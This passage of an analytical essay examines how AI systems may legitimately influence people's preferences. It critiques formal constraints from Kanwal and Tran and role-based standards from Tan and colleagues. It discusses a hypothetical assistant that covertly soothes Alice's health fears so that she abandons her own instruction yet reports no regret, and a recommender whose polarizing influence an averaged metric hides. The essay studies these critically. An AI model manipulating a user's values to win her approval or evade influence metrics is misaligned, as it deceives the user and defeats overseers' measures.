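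They also describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana off the couch. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once a nudge has energized her, she is glad of it and wants the system to nudge her whenever she is tired. The scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people think the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. No rule based only on the scores can do both.

Second-order preferences may not provide what is missing, because a person can view a change differently before and after it. Carroll and colleagues say that their model can't represent second-order preferences explicitly, since a reward function scores what the system does but not the change from one θ to another. They suggest allowing it to score such changes. The added scores would separate the two cases if tired Diana wishes she were more energetic and ordinary Bob has no wish to become a believer. But tired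 Diana may resent the idea of self-improvement, so that only her energized self approves, and Bob the believer also approves of what happened to him. Each version of a person would then have its own score for the change, and someone would again have to decide whose score counts, much as one would expect from Watson's objection.

Keswani and colleagues face the same problem with their kidney data, since they want AI systems to respond to legitimate preference changes and perhaps ignore illegitimate ones.

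### Five limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that AI systems will inevitably change what people want, and try to say which changes are acceptable. They divide preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, identity, and values. Frankfurt's higher-order preferences belong to the identity layer.

Their model keeps track of the world, the person's preferences θ(*t*) and her beliefs *b*(*t*) at each time *t*. All three depend on what the system does and on how its designers have it present information and ask questions. The system tries to improve the person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only through policies that satisfy five constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

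| Constraint | What it limits | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of preference | Σ γᵗ *C*(*t*) ≤ ε₁ |
| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction with how things went, judged at the end | *D*(τ; θ(*T*)) ≤ ε₂ |
| Bounded influence | Distance from where preferences would otherwise be | Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and each Δ(*t*) ≤ δ |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences | expected error in *b*(*t* + 1) ≤ error in *b*(*t*) |
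| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while the system is unsure what she wants | No inequality given |

Inner coherence adds up the conflict *C*(*t*) over time, and the factor γ can make distant conflicts count for less. A man has such a conflict if he works overtime to support his family and the overtime keeps him away from them. The intended solution is to revise his goal of working overtime so that it serves his commitment to his family again. But the formula measures only the conflict, which would also disappear if he stopped caring about his family.

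The unwilling addict shows how serious this problem is. Suppose his craving gives taking the drug a probability of 0.9 and his higher-level commitments give it 0.1. If we measure conflict as the difference, it is 0.8. Treatment could remove the conflict by lowering the first probability to 0.1. Persuading him to become a willing addict could also remove it, by raising the second to 0.9. The constraint doesn't distinguish between curing the addiction and giving in to it.

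Epistemic integrity forbids the system from increasing a person's factual errors about matters that shape her preferences. It would rule out telling a smoker that cigarettes are harmless. By design, it doesn't cover moral disagreements, so it wouldn't prevent the system from persuading her, without saying anything false, that a long life matters less than an enjoyable one.

Empowerment under uncertainty requires the system to protect a person's options when it doesn't know what she wants or when her wants conflict. Researchers often measure empowerment as the mutual information between a person's actions and their outcomes, which is roughly how much her choice determines what happens. If she is equally likely to take any of eight actions and each leads to a different outcome, her empowerment is 3 bits. If four of the actions lead to one outcome and four to another, it is 1 bit. An assistant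 unsure whether a user really wants to leave her profession would avoid steps that are hard to reverse, such as letting her license lapse. Kanwal and Tran don't say how many bits the assistant should preserve, or how uncertain it must be before the constraint applies.

### Whose meta-preferences they are

Kanwal and Tran take the term "meta-preference" from Franklin and colleagues, who use it for a person's preferences about her own preferences. However, they chose the five meta-preferences in *Constructive Alignment* themselves instead of having users state them, and they describe the five as "one possible set of constraints" that reflects normative choices. They leave open the numerical limits, the measures of conflict and regret, and the baseline for judging influence, so whoever builds the system would have to choose these.

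Designers are entitled to set limits on what a system may do to a user, and limits that users can't change have the advantage that the system can't talk users out of them. But such limits are different from a user's preferences about her own wants, and the two can conflict. Suppose a smoker asks an assistant to help her lose her craving, and over several months the craving's strength falls from 0.9 to 0.1, when without help it would have stayed at 0.9. Bounded influence measures how far her preferences moved from that baseline, but not in which direction or whether she asked for the change. So under bounded influence the treatment counts as a large intrusion, just as it would if a tobacco company had moved her craving from 0.1 to 0.9.

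Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable for cases such as addiction, where protecting a person's agency may require intervention. They propose other baselines for other settings, such as a human tutor for an educational system. Someone still has to decide which cases are exceptions. If designers ask users to decide, they must again elicit second-order preferences, with the difficulties that involves.

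### Measuring influence by an average

Bounded influence is the most precisely specified of the five constraints, so it is possible to test it with numbers. Kanwal and Tran worry about recommenders whose short, exciting clips gradually put people off longer material. Suppose θ is the weight a user gives to long articles, and that it would stay at 0.8 if she didn't use the recommender:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
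|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without the recommender | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Weight with the recommender | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | |
| Divergence Δ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the budget *B* is 0.5, the recommender has exceeded it by the third week, which is the right result. Her taste has shifted by only 0.3, but the total is higher because the formula adds her distance from the baseline every week. A lasting shift of 0.1 would use up the same budget in five weeks without any further influence, so a sensible value for *B* depends on how many weeks the designers intend to count.

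Kanwal and Tran also present δ, the limit on each step, as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, not the movement since the previous week. If δ is 0.15, the recommender breaks the limit in the second week, when the distance reaches 0.2, although her taste never moves faster than 0.1 a week. A speed limit would have to compare each week's distance with the previous week's.

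A more serious flaw is that the formula averages before it measures. It defines Δ(*t*) as the distance between the person's *expected* preferences with the system and her expected preferences without it. Suppose the recommender has an equal chance of moving the user's weight from 0.8 to 1.0 or to 0.6. The expected weight is

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8,

which is the same as the baseline. The measured divergence is zero, although the recommender is certain to change her taste by 0.2. If the number stood for a political attitude, a feed that pushed half its users to the left and the other half equally far to the right would appear to have no influence at all.

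Measuring the distance first and averaging afterward would repair this example, because both outcomes lie 0.2 from the baseline, which makes the average distance 0.2. But this requires knowing where a particular user would have ended up without the system. A company can estimate the average for people without the recommender by withholding it from some users at random, but it can't observe the same person both with and without it. So where preferences would have varied anyway, the formula that experiments can estimate may miss the system's influence.

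### Endorsement after the influence

Reflective endorsement comes closest to a second-order preference, because it depends on what the person thinks of how things went. In the formula, τ stands for everything that happened up to the final time *T*, and *D* is high if, looking back, she would have preferred some readily available alternative. She judges this by θ(*T*), her preferences at time *T*, which the system has been influencing for the whole period.

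Carroll and colleagues describe a case that shows the problem. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that people are more satisfied if it soothes their worries about health than if it keeps encouraging them to eat well. So it soothes Alice, and she goes back to fast food and is truly content. She would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction, but at time *T* she has no regrets, so *D* is close to zero and the assistant satisfies the constraint.

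A system can satisfy the constraint either by doing what Alice will approve of or by changing what she approves of, and the second may well be easier. The objective that counts only Bob's final judgment has the same weakness, as does the Anthropic study's reliance on regret to detect distorted value judgments.

The other constraints offer some protection. Epistemic integrity rules out false reassurance, but the assistant could soothe Alice without false claims by making her care less about her health. Bounded influence would then have to prevent this. A tight bound keeps Alice similar enough to her original self for her approval to be meaningful, but it also stops the assistant from helping her change in ways she would welcome. Her approval means little if the bound is loose. The safeguard therefore depends on how tightly the designers set the bound, and endorsement adds the least protection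 when the system has influenced the person most.

Kanwal and Tran mention that the system could consider Alice's judgment over a period of time, not only at the end. This would catch an assistant that she resented for months before giving in, but not one that won her over in the first week. Another option is to ask what she would have thought at time *T* if she had never had the assistant. The assistant couldn't have influenced that judgment, which removes the circularity. But nobody can observe that judgment, and Carroll and colleagues point out that relying on it means giving up on AI that helps people develop better than they otherwise would.

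The most practical option may be to combine the constraint with the preferences about preference change that Franklin and colleagues describe. Before the assistant has influenced her at all, Alice could say that it may change her tastes by suggesting recipes but not by playing down her fears. Her later approval would count only if the assistant had kept to those terms. Her original terms might be foolish, so she could revise them through a procedure she had also agreed to, such as waiting a week and talking to her doctor. The assistant could still affect the revision, but it could no longer secure her consent simply by changing her.

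### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that AI systems should aim to satisfy anyone's preferences, of any order. They think an AI system should follow the normative standards that suit its social role, such as the role of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. Three of the four authors, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, also worked on the papers about Bob and about ideal preferences.

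A preference contains very little information, only that one thing ranks above another. If a woman turns down a promotion and a system records only that preference, it has no basis for deciding whether to show her the next opening. She may have disliked the longer hours, in which case a senior job with short hours would suit her. Or she may have distrusted the new boss. Tan and colleagues therefore treat choices as products of a person's reasons and values, and argue that a system should try to learn those.

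One proposal is to model a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where she can, and then decides. The second step may fail. In the proposal's example, someone must choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may have clear views about freedom and about security but no rate for trading one against the other. A conventional reward function would need a made-up rate. A system using the three-step model could tell her that her values don't settle the matter. That would also be the honest answer for the father choosing between two decent schools.

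The model still involves idealization. Tan and colleagues treat decisions people made after longer deliberation as stronger evidence, and connect preferences with how people would act if they were more thoughtful and informed. By Franklin's own argument, this favors people who trust reflection over people who trust their gut.

The role-based approach is strongest in Alice's case. A good human assistant who had promised to refuse her requests for fast food wouldn't covertly influence her until she stopped worrying about her health. This judgment doesn't depend on whether the earlier or the later Alice has more authority, or on whether she ends up content, because the objection is to how the assistant treated her. It is therefore harder for a system to meet role standards by changing the user than to gain her reflective endorsement that way.

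They are less helpful when Alice, without any prompting, asks for a burger, because a good assistant follows standing instructions but also accepts new ones. The negotiators would need a more specific rule, for example that a user can lift a restriction she placed on herself only after a day's delay. People could reasonably disagree about how long the delay should be, or whether to have one. Most of them have never thought about it, so their views may depend on whether someone describes the delay as protecting Alice from temptation or as overruling an adult about her lunch. Negotiation moves the problem of constructed preferences to the negotiators, though it also gives them a chance to argue and keeps the decision away from the assistant.

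A common standard may also fit some users badly. A norm against judging users' private quarrels would protect people who ask an assistant whether their brother is toxic, but it would stop the man with a temper from having an assistant check his messages to his ex-wife. An exception for users who have thought about the arrangement and want it would solve this, but would make the standard depend on second-order preferences again.

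The same is true of the user who can't stop asking for reassurance. A standard could require assistants to take "I can't help it" seriously and offer to help, but it couldn't determine whether she would rather have the assistant refuse, make her wait an hour, or answer once and then change the subject. The assistant would have to ask her, preferably when she isn't worried.
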